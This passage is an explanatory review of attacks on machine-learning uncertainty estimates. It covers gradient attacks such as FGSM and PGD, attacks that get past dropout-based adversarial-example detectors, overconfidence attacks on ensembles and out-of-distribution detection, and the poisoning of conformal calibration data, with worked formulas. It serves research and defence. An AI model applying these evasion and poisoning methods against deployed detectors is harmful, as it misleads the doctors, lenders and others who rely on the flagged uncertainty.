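# Attacks on uncertainty estimates in machine learning, and what they leave open about unlearning

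## How models report uncertainty and where an attacker can interfere

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how likely each prediction is to be wrong. Much of it concerns classifiers, models that sort an input such as a photograph or a loan application into one of a fixed number of classes. A classifier usually outputs a label and a confidence score, which estimates how likely the label is to be correct. People or other programs use both to decide what to do. Since 2017, researchers have shown that an attacker can distort these scores, often without changing any of the predicted labels.

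*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a doctor who reads tumour scans with the help of a model and uses its reported uncertainty to decide which scans need a closer look. If the model reports high confidence in a wrong prediction, the doctor spends no extra time on the scan and misses the error. If it reports high uncertainty for every scan, the doctor rechecks them all and gains nothing from the model. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a lender that grants loans only to the applicants its model predicts will repay with the highest confidence. An attacker who raises the model's confidence in its wrong approvals and lowers its confidence in the correct ones can lead the company to lend to borrowers who default. The attack leaves the model's accuracy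 unchanged, so a lender that monitors only accuracy won't detect it.

### Confidence from a single model

A neural network classifier first computes one raw number, called a logit, for each of its $K$ classes. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is the usual confidence score. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the three probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the model predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.84.

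This calculation does not ensure that the model is right in 84% of the cases where it reports 0.84. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the day mostly were not calibrated. They compared a five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the deep network classified more photographs correctly but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Part of their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss (the error measure it minimises) by pushing the winning probabilities closer to 1. They did not claim to have established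 the cause, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point to theoretical results in which calibration does not simply get worse as models grow.

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted label and the accuracy don't change. Developers pick the $T$ that makes the true labels most probable on a calibration set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3 for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100.

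Temperature scaling depends heavily on the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the model classifies every example in that set correctly, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain of every prediction. Scaling therefore adds overconfidence when the set was just too small to contain an error. The temperature is also fitted to one kind of data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both deteriorated on inputs from a different distribution.

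### Disagreement between models

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlap between classes in the data. For example, scans that look alike may turn out to be benign or malignant, and more training examples would not resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data did not determine the right parameters for the model, perhaps because they included few scans of this type. A single softmax score does not separate the two, and it can miss epistemic uncertainty entirely. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a two-class problem in which the network assigns probability 1 to a point far from all its training data. The learned function keeps rising beyond the training data, and softmax converts the large value into near-certainty. Such a point is an out-of-distribution input, meaning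 a kind of input the model did not train on, and the model should report high uncertainty for it.

Deep ensembles address this by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) start each network from different random parameters and train it on the same data in a different random order. They recommend five networks by default and average the networks' probabilities to get the ensemble's output.

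Suppose all five networks give "malignant" a probability of 0.6. The average is 0.6 and the variance is zero, so by the ensemble's measure the remaining uncertainty is all aleatoric. If three networks instead give 0.98 and two give 0.03, the average is still 0.6, but the variance is about 0.22, which indicates that the training data did not determine the answer. Neither the averaged probability nor its entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over the classes, distinguishes the two cases. The choice of which statistic to report therefore matters, and an attack may change one statistic while barely changing another.

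Monte Carlo dropout obtains a similar spread from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero, with a new selection each time. Developers normally turn it off when the network goes into use. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and run the same input through the network many times, getting a slightly different answer each time. The mean of the answers is the prediction, and their variance is the uncertainty. They show that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all the parameter settings that are plausible given the data. The method works without retraining on any network that already uses dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv note that for classification, the usual uncertainty score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

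Both methods multiply the computation needed for a prediction by the number of networks or passes. Some researchers have therefore turned to deterministic methods, which need only one pass. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification, for example, learns a central point for each class and measures uncertainty as the input's distance from the nearest one.

### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single label. The set is built to contain the true label with a probability the user chooses, and a larger set means more uncertainty. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which needs only a trained model and a calibration set.

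Take a hospital whose model chooses between "benign", "malignant" and "inflamed". The hospital sets aside nine scans with known diagnoses (a real calibration set would hold several hundred). For each scan it computes a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score marks a scan on which the model did badly. In increasing order the nine scores are

0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.58, 0.75, 0.90.

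The hospital wants sets that contain the true diagnosis at least 80% of the time, so the error rate $\alpha$ is 0.2. With $n = 9$ calibration scans, the method takes the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, which is 0.75. For a new scan, it keeps every label whose score is at most 0.75, which means a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives 0.50 to benign, 0.30 to malignant and 0.20 to inflamed, the set is {benign, malignant}, and the doctor knows to look again. If the model gives them 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the set is {benign}.

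The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, and for any distribution of the data. It requires only that the calibration examples and the new example be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but a scan that an attacker has altered generally does not, because no one altered the calibration scans in the same way.

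The guarantee also holds only on average across all patients, so the sets can contain the truth 95% of the time for one group and far less often for another. It doesn't limit the size of the sets either, so a bad model still reaches 80% by producing sets too large to be of use to the doctor. An attacker can therefore do damage without violating the guarantee.

### Measuring the quality of an uncertainty estimate

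According to Ledda and colleagues, an uncertainty measure is good to the extent that high values go with a high chance of error, and an attack on it succeeds by breaking that correlation. Researchers can check the correlation only over many predictions, because a single prediction doesn't come with a correct uncertainty to compare with the reported one.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

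$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is the calculation for ten predictions in two bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| above 0.5 | 6 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.18. The model is slightly underconfident in the lower bin and badly overconfident in the upper one, but ECE takes absolute values, so the total doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The Brier score doesn't use bins. It averages the squared difference between the probability given to each class and the correct value, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so lower is better.

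A model can have a perfect ECE and still not help the lender pick out the safer loans. If it reports a confidence of 0.7 for every applicant and is right about 70% of them, its ECE is zero, but its scores don't rank the applicants. The risk-coverage curve measures how well a model's confidence scores rank its predictions. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the user accepts the model's prediction, starting from the most confident, and risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a network that is about 95% accurate on a test set of small photographs but 99.5% accurate on the 80% of images where it is most confident. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.

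This measure can change substantially while accuracy stays the same. If a model gets four of five predictions right and the wrong one has the lowest confidence, the risk is 0 at every coverage level up to 80% and 0.2 at full coverage, for an average of 0.04. If the wrong prediction instead has the highest confidence, the risks are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, for an average of 0.46. In both cases the model predicts the same five labels and is 80% accurate.

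### Changing an input by its gradient

Most attacks on uncertainty borrow their machinery from older attacks on accuracy. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, and a network with parameters $\theta$ and loss $L$, it computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\bigr).$$

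The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one number per pixel, which measures how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. The method then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. This amount is called the perturbation budget, and it is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a pixel of 0.50 ends at 0.49 or 0.51, which a person would hardly notice.

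Such small changes have a large effect because there are many of them and they all push the output in the same direction. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.001 and a budget of 0.01, the shift is 1.5. Adding 1.5 to the top logit in the earlier softmax example would raise the reported confidence from 0.84 to 0.96 without changing the label. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Their results also gave reason to distrust confidence scores. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered with a large budget of 0.25, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

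FGSM takes a single step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as a method built for speed, with no attempt to find the smallest change that works. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

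$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\bigl(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has strayed too far back to the edge of the budget. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.004$, three upward steps would take a pixel from 0.50 to 0.512, and the projection returns it to 0.51. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other methods relying on gradients would not do much better, and PGD became a common yardstick for both attacks and defences.

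An attacker who targets uncertainty replaces the loss in these formulas with the reported uncertainty, $\mathcal{U}$. Ledda and colleagues write the general problem as finding the change $\delta$, within the budget, that minimises $\gamma \cdot \mathcal{U}(x + \delta)$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ lowers the uncertainty and $\gamma = -1$ raises it. The formula does not contain the true label, so the attacker does not need to know it. The attacker does need the gradient of $\mathcal{U}$, which for an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout means averaging over several networks or passes.

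### What the attacker controls and knows

The most studied attack changes the test input. It leaves the model unchanged and affects only the inputs that the attacker can reach.

An attacker can also interfere through the training data. Developers assemble large datasets from sources they cannot fully check, and in data poisoning an attacker plants crafted examples in them to make the resulting model misbehave. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that poisoning is stealthier than altering test inputs. If the calibration and test examples are untouched, those examples remain exchangeable, and the conformal sets still contain the true label as often as promised. A hospital that checked only this rate would find nothing wrong, even if the sets had doubled in size.

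Calibration data are a smaller target, but every later prediction depends on a single number computed from them. Suppose an attacker adds two mislabelled scans, with scores of 0.97 and 0.99, to the hospital's nine. With eleven scores, the required position is $\lceil 12 \times 0.8 \rceil = 10$, and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.97. The method now keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.03. The doubtful scan from before gets all three labels, and the clear one, at 0.90, gets two. Temperature scaling is vulnerable in the opposite direction. By Mattei and Loureiro's result, an attacker who removed the misclassified examples from the calibration set would drive the temperature to zero and the confidence to its maximum.

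Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and an attacker may control part of the prompt. A model's confidence can mean the probability of the next token or the likelihood that an answer to a question is correct. Mattei and Loureiro treat these as separate notions of calibration. They report that language models are fairly well calibrated on both after their initial training, but that step-by-step reasoning and later training by reinforcement learning both put this at risk. The model's estimate may therefore be unreliable even before an attacker changes the prompt.

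The remaining way for an attacker to interfere is through a deletion request. Some developers let people ask to have their data removed and carry out the request by machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen examples, called the forget set. In a malicious unlearning request, the attacker picks the forget set to damage the model that remains. The attacker may need only to withdraw genuine data, without getting crafted data into the training set as poisoning requires.

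How much the attacker knows matters as much as what the attacker can change. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only query the model or build a substitute for it. Attacks developed on a substitute often work on the target because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, models with different architectures often misclassify the same altered input. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box experiments compute gradients on an ensemble of other networks and query the target only for its predicted label. Li and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who knows neither the parameters nor the training data and instead trains a comparable model on similar data. White-box results show the most an attack can do, but black-box results are a better guide to what an outsider could do to a commercial system.

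### Two directions of attack

An overconfidence attack makes the model report less uncertainty than it should. Ledda and colleagues classify it as a breach of integrity, meaning that the system's output can no longer be trusted. The attack does harm when the prediction is wrong or the input is out-of-distribution, because a warning would have been useful in those cases. In one of their examples, police use a crowd-counting system that counts too few people in bad light. The attack makes the error margin narrow when it should be wide, so officers believe the count.

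An underconfidence attack makes the model report more uncertainty than it should. This breaches availability because users stop acting on the predictions, or spend time checking each one, even though the predictions may be as good as before. For conformal prediction, Li and colleagues describe both underconfidence and overconfidence in terms of the label sets. Underconfidence means wider sets, and overconfidence means sets that understate the uncertainty.

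An attacker can also combine the two, as in the lending example, by raising confidence in wrong predictions and lowering it in right ones. This requires knowing, or guessing well, which predictions are wrong, whereas shifting all confidence in one direction does not. An attack in either direction can be label-preserving, meaning that it leaves every predicted label unchanged, but it doesn't have to be. Ledda and colleagues' formula does not include the label, while Galil and El-Yaniv discard any change that would flip it.

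## Changing an input so that the model stops reporting doubt

Researchers first attacked uncertainty estimates because others had proposed them as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. If the alteration also raised the model's uncertainty, a developer could catch these inputs by rejecting any input whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) proposed such a detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They reasoned that an altered photograph would not arise naturally, so it should lie away from the training data, where a good uncertainty estimate is high.

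### Uncertainty as an alarm

The alarm uses Monte Carlo dropout. The network classifies an image $x$ in $T$ random passes, each of which produces a list of class probabilities $\hat{y}_t$, and the uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{y}_t^{\top}\hat{y}_t - \Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\Bigr)^{\top}\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\Bigr).$$

This is the variance of each class's probability across the passes, summed over the classes. In a two-class problem, $U$ is 0 if every pass gives the classes 0.9 and 0.1. It is 0.02 if half the passes give 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half give 0.7 and 0.3. It is 0.32 if half give 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half give 0.1 and 0.9.

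Feinman and colleagues tried several attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the attacks raised the uncertainty. The one from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, known as the C&W attack, raised it for 98.5% of the digits and 92.9% of the photographs. A repeated-step version of FGSM raised it for 83.4% of the photographs when it stopped as soon as the label changed, but for only 4.0% when it continued well past that point. An attacker could therefore avoid raising the uncertainty for many photographs by pushing them further into the wrong class.

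To cover such cases, Feinman and colleagues added a second measure, which estimates how close the network's internal representation of an image is to those of training images with the predicted label. A detector combining both measures scored altered photographs as more suspicious than ordinary or randomly noisy ones in about 86% of comparisons.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested the dropout alarm on its own, as one of ten detection methods. They used 30 passes and rejected any image with $U$ above 0.02. The alarm caught 96% of digits altered by FGSM and another weak attack, and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of unaltered digits. (This figure comes from Carlini and Wagner's test on MNIST, though Ledda and colleagues credit it to Feinman and colleagues and to CIFAR-10.) The alarm caught 75% of digits and 95% of photographs altered by the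 stronger C&W attack.

These results assume an attacker who doesn't know about the alarm. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for someone who does. They first treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class with a score that depended on $U$, and searched for images that the combined system would put in a wrong class other than the eleventh. This mostly failed, and the alarm still caught 60% of the images. The C&W attack uses a single constant to balance keeping the change small against fooling the system. Because $U$ comes from softmax probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, no value of the constant worked well.

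Their second attempt left $U$ out altogether. They drew $K$ fixed versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and minimised the sum of the ordinary attack losses:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Bigl(\max_{i \neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Bigr).$$

Here $Z_j$ contains the logits of version $j$, $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants, and $\kappa$ sets how far $t$ must lead the other classes before the loss stops falling. If $t$ leads in every sampled version, it will almost certainly lead in any new random pass. The passes then agree, so the variance falls even though the attacker doesn't target it directly. This attack got past the alarm 98% of the time.

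Attacking the dropout defence required larger changes than attacking an undefended network. The average distance between the original and altered digits rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people would notice. For CIFAR-10 the distance grew fivefold to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken. The attack also worked without access to the target's parameters. When they crafted altered digits on a network trained on different data, 90% of them fooled the target, and increasing the distortion by a further 15% raised this to 98%.

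Gaussian process classifiers seemed to offer a sounder alarm. They average over all the functions that are plausible given the training data, and measure uncertainty by how much those functions differ. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, found that even untuned uncertainty thresholds on such models rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. A year later much the same group broke this defence. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, searched for the smallest change $\delta$ that satisfies two conditions:

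$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \mathrm{uncertainty}(x).$$

The altered input is misclassified with high confidence and no more uncertainty than the original. The reported success rate is 100%, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. Keeping the uncertainty from rising required almost no extra change to the input. For a classifier that separates 3s from 8s, the average change was 0.030 with this condition and 0.029 without it.

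Grosse and colleagues then tested the same inputs on a Bayesian neural network, which they had not used to craft them. This network was more certain of its right answers than its wrong ones on ordinary data, but the pattern reversed on the altered inputs, where it often reported low uncertainty for wrong answers. The experiments covered only two-class problems, and the Gaussian process learned from 750 examples, so the results don't show how much harder the attack becomes on larger tasks.

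### Attacking uncertainty for its own sake

All these attackers wanted a wrong label and lowered the uncertainty only to avoid detection. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier et al., 2020) attacks the uncertainty alone. It studies Dirichlet-based models, which estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. For each class $c$, the model outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$, which works like a count of the examples that support that class. The probability of class $c$ is its share of the total, $\alpha_c / \alpha_0$. Counts of 90 and 10 give the same probabilities as counts of 0.9 and 0.1, but the larger total indicates that the model has seen many similar inputs.

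Kopetzki and colleagues used PGD to attack an uncertainty measure computed from these counts, making familiar images look unfamiliar to the model or unfamiliar images look familiar. They tested four models trained on CIFAR-10, which had to distinguish its photographs from those in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. One model's detection score started at 81.8 out of a perfect 100. It fell to 23.3 when they altered the house numbers by a distance of 0.5, and to 22.4 when they altered the CIFAR-10 photographs instead. The other three models' scores also fell quickly under both attacks.

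The same experiments weakened the case for using uncertainty to detect attacks. None of the four models reliably detected images that PGD had altered only to change the predicted label. These images often had about the same uncertainty as the originals, even though the attack was not designed to control it.

Ledda and colleagues extended the attack to Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which are more widely used. Their general formula covers two directions, but they implemented only the overconfidence attack ($\gamma = 1$), which minimises the reported uncertainty within the budget. They left the underconfidence attack ($\gamma = -1$) for future work. For dropout and ensembles, they compared three ways to carry out the overconfidence attack.

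The minimum-variance attack takes the formula literally. With $f^{\theta_s}$ as the output of pass or network $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_S$ as the average of all $S$ outputs, it solves

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f^{\theta_s}(x+\delta)^{\top} f^{\theta_s}(x+\delta) - \mathbb{E}_S(x+\delta)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_S(x+\delta).$$

This is the quantity $U$ from the dropout alarm, which the attacker now minimises directly.

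The auto-target attack adapts Carlini and Wagner's idea. It picks the most likely incorrect class, $c$, and raises its average probability:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log\bigl(\mathbb{E}_S(x+\delta)_c\bigr).$$

If the average probability of $c$ approaches 1, every pass must give $c$ a probability close to 1, so the passes agree. Before that, however, the variance rises. Suppose that all passes initially give "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, so that $U$ is 0. As the attack moves the image towards "dog", it crosses the boundary between the two classes, where some passes still give "cat" the higher probability and others already favour "dog". If half the passes give "cat" 0.9 and the other half give "dog" 0.9, $U$ reaches 0.32, and it returns to 0 only once all the passes favour "dog". An attacker whose budget runs out near the boundary is left with an image that has higher uncertainty than the original.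 Ledda and colleagues point out that an attacker who cares only about uncertainty should therefore save the version with the lowest uncertainty, even if the model still classifies it correctly, whereas standard attacks save an image once the model misclassifies it.

The stabilizing attack avoids the crossing. It uses the same loss but chooses the class that the model already considers most likely:

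$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log\bigl(\mathbb{E}_S(x+\delta)_{\hat{c}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{c} = \arg\max_i\, \mathbb{E}_S(x)_i.$$

The stabilizing attack also works when the minimum-variance attack has no variance to reduce. In the earlier example, five networks all give "malignant" a probability of 0.6, so the variance is zero but the entropy is high. The stabilizing attack pushes all five probabilities towards 1, which lowers the entropy and keeps the variance low.

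DUQ makes the attacker's task easier. It has only one set of parameters, so the attacker doesn't need to average over passes. Its uncertainty is the distance $d$ from the network's internal representation of the image, $f^{\theta}(x)$, to the nearest class centre, so the attack only has to shorten that distance:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; d\bigl(f^{\theta}(x+\delta),\, e_c\bigr),$$

where $e_c$ is the centre of the chosen class. The nearest centre is the easiest target. An attacker who also wants a wrong label can aim for a different centre, and reaching it changes the label and lowers the uncertainty at the same time.

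### Results on familiar and unfamiliar photographs

Ledda and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with standard ResNet image classifiers. They either built dropout in during training or added it to a finished network, and their ensembles had five members. The attacks on dropout and ensembles ran PGD for 150 steps, with 30 random passes per step. The perturbation budget ranged from 1/255 to 8/255, or one to eight of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image.

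All three attacks lowered the uncertainty. The stabilizing attack worked best against dropout, for both variance and entropy. Neither it nor the minimum-variance attack reduced accuracy. The auto-target attack was less efficient at small budgets because it first had to move the image across the decision boundary.

The most surprising result was that the ensembles lost more of their uncertainty than the networks with built-in dropout, though both started with about the same amount. At a budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced the ensembles' variance to around $10^{-6}$ and the dropout networks' variance to around $10^{-4}$. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested, though other studies disagree about how robust ensembles are. They also suggest that an ensemble with more than five members might be more robust, but it would need more computation.

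To measure the harm on out-of-distribution inputs, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 photographs from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the models had never learned. The models rejected the most uncertain photographs first, and the researchers tracked accuracy on the rest. Every accepted CIFAR-100 photograph counts as an error, so without rejection the accuracy can't exceed 600 out of 1,500, or 40%. A model with ideal uncertainty estimates would reject the 900 unfamiliar photographs first and keep the 600 it can classify.

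Without an attack, all the methods were reasonably good at rejecting unfamiliar photographs first. As the attacks were allowed to alter those photographs more, the order deteriorated and eventually reversed, so the models rejected familiar photographs first. If the reversal is complete, a user who discards the model's 600 most doubtful predictions keeps 900 that are all wrong. Discarding predictions at random would then be better. Dropout resisted the attacks best in this test. The minimum-variance attack did less damage to built-in dropout than the stabilizing attack did.

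With DUQ, even small changes damaged the order of rejection, but accuracy did not fall to zero at the larger budgets. Ledda and colleagues suggest that DUQ may place unfamiliar images so far from every class centre that the attack cannot easily bring them close. Another possible explanation is that the attack took only ten steps of 0.001 each, which can move a pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255, from its starting value. Unless the attack started from a random point, it could not have used the rest of an 8/255 budget, and a longer attack might have done more damage.

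### When the model labels every pixel

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class to each pixel, for example to outline a tumour on a scan. It also gives an uncertainty for each pixel, usually highest along the edges of objects. Ledda and colleagues attacked a segmentation network trained on everyday photographs, with a budget of 2/255. The minimum-variance attack lowered the overall variance but had less effect along the edges. They explain that the network has to switch abruptly between classes there, which makes some uncertainty hard to avoid.

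They got around this by removing the edges. The uniform segmentation target attack pushes every pixel $\omega$ in the image $\Omega$ towards a single class $c$:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; -\sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \log\bigl(f(x+\delta)_{\omega,c}\bigr).$$

The best choice for $c$ is the class that already covers most of the image, usually the background. Fewer pixels then have to change class, and the surrounding background makes them easier to change. In the two example images from Ledda and colleagues, the attack lowered both variance and entropy at every pixel. A version that targeted a wrong class across the image changed the labels of a large region but reduced the uncertainty less.

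The uniform attack makes the network label objects as background, whereas the stabilizing attack on a classifier preserves labels. An attacker using the same method on a medical scan would aim to remove the tumour's outline along with the uncertainty that might have led a doctor to look for it. Two examples show that this can happen, but not how often it would.

### Pushing unfamiliar images towards a known class

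*On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) used the idea behind the stabilizing attack a year before Ledda and colleagues, but only on out-of-distribution images. It gives the example of a self-driving car trained on ordinary road scenes that meets extreme weather. The car's vision system should report high uncertainty, but an attacker who alters the camera images could make it treat them as familiar.

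An out-of-distribution image has no correct label among the model's classes, so the attack uses the model's own prediction. Each step first finds the class that the model currently considers most likely, $\hat{y}$, and then moves the image to make that class more likely still:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\bigl(x' - \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', \hat{y}))\bigr).$$

This is PGD with step size $\eta$, except that $\hat{y}$ replaces the true label and the minus sign makes the loss fall instead of rise. Choosing the most likely class keeps the path short, because the image moves towards the closest class region.

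Zeng and colleagues used images of the letters A to J from the NotMNIST dataset to test models trained on MNIST digits, and SVHN house numbers to test models trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked deep ensembles, DUQ, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE) and the Spectral-Normalized Gaussian Process (SNGP). The last two use a neural network to extract features from the image and a Gaussian process to estimate the uncertainty. The attacker had full access to the models and a budget of 0.1 for the letters and 0.016 (about 4/255) for the house numbers.

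They recorded the average entropy of the predictions and the rejection rate, the share of images on which the model's top confidence is below 0.9. Since every image is out-of-distribution, an ideal model would reject them all. The table shows both measures before and after the attack.

| Method | Entropy, letters | Rejected, letters | Entropy, house numbers | Rejected, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
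| Deep ensemble | 0.42 → 0.26 | 44% → 26% | 0.45 → 0.34 | 53% → 43% |
| DUQ | 1.29 → 1.02 | 98% → 78% | 1.32 → 0.56 | 100% → 72% |
| DUE | 0.83 → 0.09 | 69% → 1% | 1.26 → 1.05 | 95% → 81% |
| SNGP | 1.22 → 0.23 | 80% → 17% | 1.04 → 0.04 | 90% → 2% |

SNGP did badly on both tasks. Before the attack it rejected 90% of the house numbers, but afterwards it accepted nearly all of them as photographs of animals or vehicles. DUE rejected almost none of the altered letters but still rejected 81% of the altered house numbers, so a developer who had tested it only on house numbers would have thought it fairly robust. In one successful attack on DUE, with a budget of 0.031, the model's confidence that a house number 4 was an aeroplane rose from about 50% to more than 90%.

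The comparison between methods also depends on the size of the budget. At the smallest budget, 0.016, DUQ and DUE were fairly close, with DUQ still rejecting 72% of the house numbers and DUE about 80%. DUQ's rejection rate fell to 13% at 0.031 and 4% at 0.063, while DUE's stayed at about 80%.

The figures for the ensemble need more caution. It was already a poor detector, accepting about half of the unaltered unfamiliar images. Zeng and colleagues also attacked it with one step instead of ten, for a fair comparison with ensembles whose members had trained on images altered in one step. (Those adversarially trained ensembles rejected more images, but the attack still lowered their rejection rates.) At larger budgets, the single-step attack made the plain ensemble reject more of the house numbers. It rejected 53% of them unaltered, 59% at a budget of 0.031 and 76% at 0.063.

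Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the best budget differing between datasets. The single step is probably another cause, because it follows the gradient at the original image, and over a long distance that direction may no longer raise confidence. An attack with many steps recomputes the gradient along the way, and the 150-step attacks of Ledda and colleagues kept lowering the uncertainty of five-member ensembles as the budget grew to 8/255 (0.031). The single-step results therefore probably understate how much an attacker could raise an ensemble's confidence in unfamiliar images.

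## Changing inputs so that wrong answers look surer than right ones

Raising all of a model's confidence scores does not always mislead its users. If the order of the scores stays the same, a lender that funds the half of its predicted repayers with the highest scores lends to the same people as before. Galil and El-Yaniv therefore designed Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) to change the order, making a model more confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones without changing any predicted label. They acknowledge that Kopetzki and colleagues had already considered a similar attack for Dirichlet-based models. ACE works on the more common uncertainty methods, and the attacker doesn't need the model's parameters.

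### Reversing the order

Write $\kappa(x)$ for the confidence score of the model's prediction on input $x$. The score can be any number and doesn't have to be a probability. With $\hat{y}$ as the predicted label and $y$ as the true one, Galil and El-Yaniv call a score optimal if, for any two inputs,

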